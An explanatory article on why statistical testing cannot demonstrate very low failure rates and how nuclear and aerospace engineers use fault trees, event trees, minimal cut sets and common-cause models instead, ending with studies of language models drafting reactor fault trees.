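# Validating safety by mechanistic models instead of observed failures, from nuclear and aerospace engineering to neural networks

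## Why testing cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail in two ways. In outcome sampling, they run the system, or many copies of it, and count the failures. Alternatively, they build a mechanistic model, which describes the system's parts and how they interact, and use it to derive the ways the system can fail and how likely each one is. Counting needs fewer assumptions and is usually sufficient when failures are common enough to count. The nuclear and aerospace industries turned to models because the failures they fear most are too rare for that.

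Airliners are the standard example. Under US regulations, as revised by the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a manufacturer must show that any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is "extremely improbable". The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), expresses this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Such a condition is not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. The manufacturer must therefore estimate the probability of an event that, if the design is good, nobody has observed.

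The same difficulty now arises for neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Training adjusts the weights automatically, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs score well. Developers can test a network on many inputs, but a failure that occurs once in billions of uses may never appear in the tests. It is an open question whether a model of the network's internal workings, or an estimate computed from its weights, could put an upper limit on the probability of such a failure.

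A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, the natural unit is the hour. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers use the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed a system and checked their model of it. An airliner's envelope includes everything the flight manual permits, plus the turbulence, lightning and rain that a crew can reasonably expect to meet.

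Two parts are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If each of two pumps fails to start once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, both will fail once in a million demands. If a single flood can stop both, both may fail closer to once in a thousand demands.

Engineers also separate chance variation from lack of knowledge. Because of chance variation, someone who knows that a pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours still cannot predict when the next failure will come. Lack of knowledge means not knowing that average, or not knowing whether the tested pump was like the pumps in service. More evidence reduces lack of knowledge but not chance variation. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that much of the uncertainty about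 safety claims comes from lack of knowledge, and that expert judgement will therefore remain part of making such claims.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA recounts the rough origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure in an appendix to its guidance. When British regulators certified Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed one catastrophe per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, from all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has not changed the values since. Under its guidance, a manufacturer whose calculation comes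 out at 10⁻⁹ still fails to comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour seems less extreme for a fleet of aircraft than for a single one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. They did not find the requirement unreasonable, since the system is probably one of many critical systems on board, but it is hard to show that a design meets it.

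### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and sees no failure. Suppose too that every run has the same probability p of failing and that the runs are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would have been a remarkable piece of luck, so the tester can ask how large p could be before the luck becomes implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%, the limiting value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

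p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, p is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can say, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 3%.

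The same calculation works for hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives λ ≈ 3/T. A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates these multiples for the safety levels of an international industrial standard. The values for the rates that matter here are as follows.

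| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free running for 95% confidence | Failure-free running for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) | 46,000 hours (5.3 years) |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (530,000 years) |

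The test hours can be split among several copies of the system, but 1,000 aircraft each flying about 3,300 hours a year would still take about 900 years to accumulate 3 billion hours.

The 95% is the approximate chance that a test this long would reject a system that just misses the requirement, not the probability that the system is safe. The test would also reject a system that just meets the requirement about as often, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without failing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the regulator requires. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

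Bayesian statistics, which expresses conclusions as degrees of belief, gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

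Engineers always know something about a real aircraft before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same point about every event that is possible but has not yet occurred, and argues that analysts should include what they know in the calculation from the start. It also warns that using a 95% upper bound to be conservative can backfire when someone reuses the bound in a later decision. For example, a hospital that compared two operations by this bound, 3/n, would prefer the one performed more often, even if neither had ever gone wrong.

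In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, but the tester has time for only a thousand hours of testing. An observer can conclude that the system meets this goal only if they more or less believed it did before the test. The test adds very little support for that belief, so it has to be justified in some other way, and a mechanistic model is one way to do it.

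### Waiting for the first failure

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, approached the problem from the test bench. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their paper appeared in 1993, the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's. In an ordinary life test an engineer puts n units into operation under real conditions, replaces each one that fails, and stops after r failures. If a unit runs for μ hours on average before failing, the test will take about μr/n hours. Butler and Finelli took a requirement of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each, which makes μ about 10¹⁰ hours. (Per hour, this is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹.)

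Butler and Finelli then set r, the number of failures that ends the test, to 1, the smallest possible value. With a single unit, the expected wait for that failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten units in parallel reduces the wait to 114,000 years, a hundred units to 11,400, and 10,000 units to 114. These figures are optimistic, because one failure is a very poor basis for an estimate and a serious test would wait for several. The systems are also expensive, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten units on test.

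### Extrapolating from bugs already removed

Developers test a program, repair the bugs they find and test again, and the failure rate falls as they go. A statistician can fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to that record and extend it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Perhaps this prediction could establish failure rates too low for direct testing to demonstrate.

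Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure probabilities from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In the program labelled A1, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the removal of one bug, 11% after two and 0.08% after six. The logarithm of the failure probability fell roughly along a straight line, which they extended. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight means a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The extended line reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it at normal running speed would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the straight line continues for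 another eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data, which nobody can check.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that some bugs cause failures far more often than others. Testing finds the frequent ones first, so each later bug takes longer to find and its removal improves the program by less. In one command and control system, testers needed 6,380 seconds of running to reach an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds, so the testing took 22 times as long as the mean it established. By the time the estimated mean had risen to 1,054 seconds, the testing had taken 70 times as long as the mean. In a large set of problem reports on IBM software, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults, and removing any one of them barely changes its failure rate.

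A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it could be, and the program's history before the repair contains no information about that fault. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software at any level of reliability. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change, so the zero-failure bound applies again.

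Faster testing can avoid the need for centuries of tests only if a system receives very few inputs in service and can be run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing, and a system with one input a month only 16 days. But a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, and that rate cannot be reduced. Systems with few inputs also tend to do more computing per input, so each test takes longer. Butler and Finelli also combined accelerated testing with a growth model for a system with one input a minute. They calculated that even with tests running a thousand times faster than operation, finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years.

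### The test has to resemble the use

All of these calculations generously assume that the test draws its conditions from the same distribution as future use. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. Operating systems that hardly ever crash at one site can crash often at another, and he knew of no way to work out from tests in one environment how a program would behave in a different one.

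Test conditions have to match future use very closely. Suppose that one hour in a million of future use brings a condition that the test never included, and that the system always fails in it. The true failure rate would then be at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however long the test ran without a failure. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour with test results, a tester would have to know that conditions missing from the test will make up less than about a billionth of future use, or have a separate reason to think they are harmless. Running the test longer cannot establish either of these, because it only shows how the system behaves under the test conditions.

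Ladkin, who has advised industry on these methods, gives two examples. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which technicians enter through a specific combination of inputs and in which the normal function stops working. The operating history a supplier gives a customer usually leaves this mode out. If the customer's application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its use matches the recorded history in every other respect. In the other example, a developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

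A long log without failures can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears. Ladkin describes a client who wants to use an operating system for a function that may fail at most once in 10⁷ hours, and has detailed records of about 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is more than enough by the arithmetic above, but an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything since it started up. The natural unit of testing is therefore one complete session, from start to shutdown, with all its inputs and their timing. Hardly any two sessions are alike, so the log covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sessions. The client would have to show that future sessions will follow the same distribution as those in the log, and Ladkin does not see how anyone could do this in practice.

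He adds that the observers must have noticed every failure, including any that another failure hid. This condition matters more now that computing is cheap. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper after some twenty years and agreed that testers could now simulate far more operation than before. The doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. If the oracle misses one kind of error, it will keep missing it however many tests are run.

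A December 2025 contribution to the System Safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong but defends the calculation because it gives the best case. If a claim fails even when all the evidence is assumed to be relevant, there is no need to argue about the assumptions. Companies still make such claims.

Sampling also fails when engineers cannot let a failure happen repeatedly. A life test needs at least one failure to produce an estimate, and another unit to replace the one that failed. Engineers can burn out a hundred relays this way, but they cannot melt down a hundred reactors. A catastrophe that nobody can reverse, or that destroys the people keeping the records, can happen at most once. Until it happens, the record shows zero failures whether the system is very safe or has merely been lucky, and afterwards nobody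 is in a position to use the data. Estimates of the probability of such a failure have to come from something other than its own history.

### Claims that testing can settle

Testing is still useful for ordinary purposes. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that a protection system fails no more than once in a thousand demands requires about 4,600 failure-free demands. For once in ten thousand, it requires 46,000. Tests of this size are feasible because a reactor protection system starts afresh for each demand and finishes quickly. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale for the software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, after the plant was licensed.

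Testing before licensing was intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so the assessors also had to consider an analysis of the code and evidence about how the developers had worked. They concluded that the combined evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, but not the original target of 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant found that 10⁻³ was sufficient. Relaxing a requirement to a level the evidence supports is reasonable, at least when the rest of the plant can compensate for the higher failure probability.

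Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that developers of self-driving cars would need to drive them hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The lower end of that range follows from the rule of three. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the RAND report, test fleets would have needed at least decades to drive that far.

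Since then one company, Waymo, has come close to that distance by carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis. By March 2026 its cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human at the wheel. Over that distance Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three such crashes where one would expect about fifty, a difference too large to be due to chance. The same mileage would still be slightly too short to show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and there would be none by chance about 9% of the time.

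The company's figures for Atlanta show the same contrast on a smaller scale. Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions there in injury crashes and in crashes that set off an airbag, after 5.4 million miles. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had none, that would be weak evidence that they are safer, because cars with the same crash rate as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none.

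There is no single failure rate below which sampling stops working. Littlewood and Strigini are often cited for a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but in 2011 they protested that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system, on the evidence that people can collect about it and on what they can afford. In general, the number of trials has to be several times the reciprocal of the failure rate, and the test conditions have to match those of actual use. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B as a whole had to fail no more than once in 10⁷ demands; for the EPR, a later reactor design for Britain, the corresponding figure was one in 10⁹.

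The gap between what engineers can test and what regulators ask for is easier to close for parts than for whole systems. A manufacturer can test a valve or a relay to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per demand, and often has years of service records from the same part in other machines. If an accident requires two such parts to fail together, and they fail independently, engineers can estimate its probability without observing the accident by multiplying the two failure probabilities, which gives a figure between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. With a third independent part, the estimate can reach 10⁻⁹. These estimates are sound only if the model includes the right parts and the parts really are independent. Butler and Finelli accept the independence assumption for electrically isolated hardware but reject it for separately written versions of the same program.

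## Building fault trees and event trees and putting numbers in them

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers list the ways a system can reach a harmful state and calculate how likely each one is. For a reactor, which has thousands of safety components, most of the work is finding the combinations of component failures that would cause an accident. Multiplying the failure probabilities within each combination is then easy.

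An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system, which engineers call the top event, and traces it back to combinations of failures in its parts. In a full analysis, the event trees set out the possible accidents, and the fault trees give the probability that each safeguard fails.

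### From missiles to reactors

The idea of combining small failures is older than the diagrams. In 1953 General Electric's statistics director at Hanford, where the company ran the US government's plutonium reactors, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of minor malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would study each link separately and then combine the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company concluded eight months later that it could not obtain realistic probabilities this way. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, and the failure records did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and engineers also did not know each other's fields.

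Fault trees made the search for paths to failure systematic. Engineers on the US Minuteman missile programme used them in the 1960s, and other aerospace projects and the nuclear industry soon adopted them. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

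Reactor regulators had the opposite problem, because their estimates of accident probability looked too low. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The AEC attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which several parts fail from one shared cause.

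In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for another attempt. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to combine fault trees with more powerful computers and the growing body of operating data. He warned the AEC that the results might be inaccurate, and its technical adviser answered that they might have to learn by trying. The work took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. By the time it was finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator, and the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its document number.

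American commercial reactors of the type the study covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could show only that a core melts less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was once in 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 300 times lower, and it came almost entirely from the model. Reviewers soon objected to how confidently the summary presented such numbers, but they endorsed the method. In 1990 the NRC published a successor, NUREG-1150, which covered five American plants, and in 1995 it formally endorsed the use of PRA in regulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that the nuclear industry still combines PRA with older, deterministic analyses. In these analyses, designers postulate a fixed set of accidents and show that the plant can withstand them.

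### Initiating events and the event tree

An analysis starts with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that require the safeguards to act. The *Reactor Safety Study* sorted them into two broad groups, loss-of-coolant accidents and transients. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, pump, valve or vessel breaks and the high-pressure water that cools the reactor escapes. A transient is a condition that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. Shutting down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so it still needs cooling.

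The study's analysts also worked backwards from the harm. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and fuel melts only if the cooling fails or the core produces more heat than the cooling can remove, so they could discard events that would cause neither. The NRC conceded that nobody could prove the list complete, but considered it unlikely that an omission would change the overall risk much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify and specify the failure modes in advance.

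The analyst then draws an event tree for each initiating event. After a pipe break, the first fork might be whether emergency cooling starts. The second might be whether water sprays wash radioactive material out of the air in the containment building, and the third whether the building stays intact. Three forks give eight paths, minus any the analyst removes as physically impossible. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of the outcome at each fork, given everything that has already happened on that path.

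The *Reactor Safety Study* defined thousands of such paths. To estimate deaths and injuries, its analysts combined the possible releases with weather records from reactor sites and census data on nearby residents, which gave 140,000 combinations.

An invented plant with illustrative numbers can show the remaining steps. Its normal cooling fails once in ten years on average, and emergency cooling then has to start. The emergency system has two trains, duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. Each train has a pump that fails with probability 3 × 10⁻³ per demand and a valve that fails with probability 10⁻³. Both trains need the same power supply, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The event tree has one fork, where emergency cooling either works or fails, and the analyst needs a fault tree to find the probability that it fails.

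### Drawing the fault tree

The choice of top event determines the structure of the fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a supply line that has two components in series. If the top event is "no flow", any one of three failures is enough: the source provides nothing, the first component blocks the flow, or the second one does. The analyst joins these with an OR gate. If the top event is unwanted flow, the source has to release fluid and both components have to let it through, so the analyst joins these three events with an AND gate. Each top event therefore needs its own tree.

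The analyst works down from the top event, looking only for immediate causes at each step. Suppose a device D should pass a signal on to E whenever it receives one from B or C. If E gets no signal, the immediate cause is that D sent none. D may have received no signal, or it may have received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who goes straight from E getting no signal to D receiving none leaves D's own failure out of the tree.

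Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a checklist of the three ways a part can fail. It may break under conditions it was designed for, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. It may break because conditions exceed what it was designed for. Or it may be sound but receive a wrong command or no power. If a part's normal operation would let an accident continue, the analyst must assume that the part works normally rather than count on a lucky failure to stop the accident.

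Each branch ends in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further and which need probabilities for the calculation. A valve has over a hundred parts, but failure records usually cover whole valves, so modelling the parts would add work and uncertainty. In the experience of Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts break events down too far more often than not far enough. But they must break them down far enough to find anything that two branches share.

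Analysts usually omit faults in wiring and piping, which are rare compared with failures of pumps and valves. Unless they have a specific reason to include it, they also omit operation outside design conditions, so the resulting probability applies only within those conditions.

For the invented plant, the top event is that no emergency cooling water reaches the reactor after normal cooling fails. Either train is enough, so an AND gate joins "train 1 fails" and "train 2 fails". Under each of these, an OR gate joins pump failure, valve failure and loss of the power supply. The power supply appears twice, once under each train.

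### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. Analysts find the cut sets by writing the tree as an equation, with + for "or" and multiplication for "and". If P₁ and P₂ are failures of the pumps, V₁ and V₂ failures of the valves, and S the loss of the power supply, the top event T is

T = (P₁ + V₁ + S)(P₂ + V₂ + S)

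Multiplying out gives nine combinations. One is S and S, which is simply S. Four others combine S with a pump or valve failure, and these are redundant because S is enough alone. Five minimal cut sets remain:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Power supply fails | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pump 1 and pump 2 fail | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pump 1 and valve 2 fail | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Valve 1 and pump 2 fail | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
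| Valve 1 and valve 2 fail | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **Total** | **26 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵** |

Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total, because two cut sets can occur at once, but with numbers this small the error is negligible. Skipping the reduction would be a more serious mistake. Each train fails with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³, and squaring that gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because it treats the shared power supply as if each train had its own.

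Real systems can have thousands of cut sets. Software finds them and can skip those with a probability below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². Two analysts may draw different fault trees for the same system and still get the same cut sets, just as A(B + C) equals AB + AC.

### Where the numbers come from

The best source for a part's failure rate is the service record of the same part in the same use. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the other sources in this order: service records of similar parts, life tests, supplier data, databases, and general reliability handbooks. The data also have to match the failure mode and the part boundary used in the tree. A valve fails to open at a different rate than it leaks. If a database counts failures of a pump's power supply as pump failures, the analyst must not count them again elsewhere in the tree.

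A part that must run for a time t at a constant failure rate λ fails with a probability of about λt, as long as λt is small. An emergency pump is idle most of the time, and it may have broken at any time since its last test. If it breaks at rate λ while idle and operators test it every T hours, its average probability of being broken when needed is about λT/2. A pump that breaks on average once in 120,000 idle hours and is tested every 30 days has a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻³, the figure used above for the invented plant. Testing it twice as often would halve that probability.

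Analysts often have a general record for a type of part and a short record from their own plant, and they combine the two by Bayesian updating. Suppose the general record for pumps gives a rate of three failures per 1,000 starts, and the analyst decides to give it the weight of 1,000 starts. The plant's pumps then fail once in 500 starts. The updated estimate is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 500), or about 2.7 × 10⁻³ failures per start. The plant's record has more influence as it grows, but the weight given to the general record is the analyst's judgement.

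Sometimes analysts have to rely much more on judgement. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce part of the data that NASA used for the space shuttle, which combined historical records with expert opinion. One entry covers a burst disk, a safety seal in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. The table lists no failures and no hours of exposure for the disk, so its leak rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is not an observation of the disk, though it still has a place in the calculation. Over 217.5 hours, this rate makes a leak about 0.6% likely. The stated uncertainty is a factor of 15 in each direction around the median, so the upper bound is 225 times the lower one.

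### Human error

People can cause a failure, fail to repair one, or make one worse, and analysts treat these cases differently. If a maintenance error disables a single pump, they can include it in the pump's failure probability. If the same error could disable both pumps, they make it a separate event and enter it everywhere it has an effect, so that it shows up as a shared cause when they reduce the tree to cut sets. Errors that start accidents usually belong in the frequency of the initiating event, unless they also damage a safeguard, as when one mistake cuts off normal cooling and disables a backup pump.

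During an accident, operators may skip a step in a procedure or fail to start a system. The analyst adds such an omission to the tree as a basic event, with a probability per action. Databases of human error rates often do not fit the situation, in which case analysts rely on expert opinion. Analysts commonly start with a deliberately high probability and study more closely only the errors that noticeably change the result.

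Analysts generally leave out unforeseen actions, such as an operator switching off a system that should stay on. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that the range of possible actions is almost unlimited and their probabilities are hard to assess. This gap is serious because operators who misunderstand an accident can make it worse by doing something that seems sensible to them.

### Adding dependence

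The 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the invented plant accounts for the shared power supply, which is in the tree, but not for shared causes that the tree leaves out. For example, the two pumps may have the same design flaw, or the same technician may have assembled both wrongly. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that workers had installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. Vibration, moisture or contamination can also disable several parts at once.

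The simplest way to include such causes is the beta-factor model. The beta factor is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause shared with its duplicates. In this model, a shared cause disables the part and all its duplicates. Stamatelatos and colleagues apply it to three parts that each fail once in a thousand demands. If the parts fail independently, all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁹. If 1% of each part's failures come from a shared cause, the probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. They regard calculated probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower as fictitious, because an analyst who gets such a number has generally missed a more likely route to the top event.

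In the invented plant, suppose that 10% of train failures are shared. A train fails through its pump or valve with probability 4 × 10⁻³, so the shared part is 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the independent part 3.6 × 10⁻³. Emergency cooling then fails in three ways:

| Cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| Shared cause disables both trains | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both trains fail independently | 0.13 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power supply fails | 0.10 × 10⁻⁴ |
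| **Total** | **about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴** |

The total is sixteen times higher than before, although every pump and valve is as reliable as it was. The shared cause accounts for 95% of the total. Assuming normal cooling fails once in ten years, the plant would lose all cooling about once in 24,000 years, compared with once in 385,000 years in the calculation without shared causes.

Dependence also changes which improvements are worth making. If the trains shared nothing but the power supply, adding a third train would reduce the failure probability from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. If 10% of failures were shared among all three, adding it would reduce the probability only from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. Buying the second pump from a different manufacturer, or having different people maintain it, might help far more. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* includes an appendix on methods for bounding common-mode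 failures, an older name for much the same kind of shared failure.

Safeguards at different forks of an event tree can also depend on each other. Suppose the invented plant's containment sprays share a power supply with its emergency cooling. That supply fails in one demand out of 100,000. But when emergency cooling has already failed, lost power is the cause in about one case in 42, and the sprays then fail too. Multiplying the two safeguards' separate failure probabilities would miss this dependence, so analysts combine the fault trees for a whole path before reducing them to cut sets.

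No plant will run for the 24,000 years needed to observe how often it loses all cooling, but a hundred pumps started once a month produce 1,200 starts a year and, at a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻³ per start, three or four failures. A hundred valves produce about one failure a year. The method thus uses many failure rates that people can observe to estimate one that they can't. The power supply's failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is harder to measure, since demonstrating it directly would take 300,000 demands without a failure. An analyst would normally draw a further fault tree for the power supply and look for data on its generators, batteries and switches.

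The beta factor is even harder to estimate, and it has the largest effect on the result here. At the assumed rates, an analyst would need records of about 25,000 demands to see a hundred train failures, ten of them shared, and those records would have to come from many plants with different equipment and maintenance. If the true beta factor were 1%, the invented plant's emergency cooling would fail with probability 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, and if it were 20%, with probability 8.2 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling the failure probability of the power supply would raise the probability of cooling failure by only about 2%.

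### Carrying the uncertainty through

An analyst can change one input at a time, which is called a sensitivity analysis. A fuller analysis gives every input a probability distribution that describes how uncertain the analyst is about its value. The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. The analyst can specify it with a median and an error factor. The true rate has a 5% chance of being below the median divided by the error factor, and a 5% chance of being above the median multiplied by the error factor.

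A computer then draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this 10,000 times or more. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, differs from outcome sampling because the computer samples possible input values and never runs the system. The spread of results shows how uncertain the top event's probability is, but it doesn't reflect errors in the tree itself, such as a missing branch, because every calculation uses the same tree.

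If the failure probabilities for both pumps come from the same record, and that record makes failure look too unlikely, it does so for both. The computer should therefore draw one value and use it for both pumps. With an error factor of 10, this makes the average probability that both pumps fail about seven times the square of the average for a single pump. The increase comes from uncertainty about the shared estimate, and it arises even if the pumps have no common cause of failure.

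The *Reactor Safety Study* gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. Reviewers thought this range was too narrow. The ranking of causes is usually more reliable than the estimate of the total probability, because events' contributions often differ by orders of magnitude. In many past analyses, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability.

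Analysts rank events both by how much they contribute to the risk and by what would happen if they occurred. In the invented plant, power supply failure contributes only about 2% of the risk once shared failures are included, so a more reliable supply would barely reduce that risk. But emergency cooling would certainly fail if the supply did, so the supply deserves careful maintenance.

### Fault trees drafted by AI

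Drawing fault trees by hand is slow, and a design change can mean revising them, so several groups have tried using large language models to draft them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, tested this on the auxiliary feedwater system of a Korean reactor design, for which experts had already drawn a tree. They configured a GPT model to follow fixed drawing rules and gave it the piping diagram, a written description and a list of failure modes. The resulting tree had 6,184 minimal cut sets and a top-event probability of 1.450 × 10⁻⁵, both the same as in the experts' tree. Twenty runs gave identical results.

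This is strong evidence that a model can work out the logic of a real safety system from its documents. It is weaker evidence that a model can do the rest of an analyst's job, because Kim and Kim also supplied the failure probabilities and the groups of parts that could fail from a common cause. The model did not have to discover an unlisted failure mode or identify a weakness shared by two pumps. Kim and Kim's *Fault Tree Automation Through a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model* reports expert-level accuracy in several other case studies on nuclear systems.

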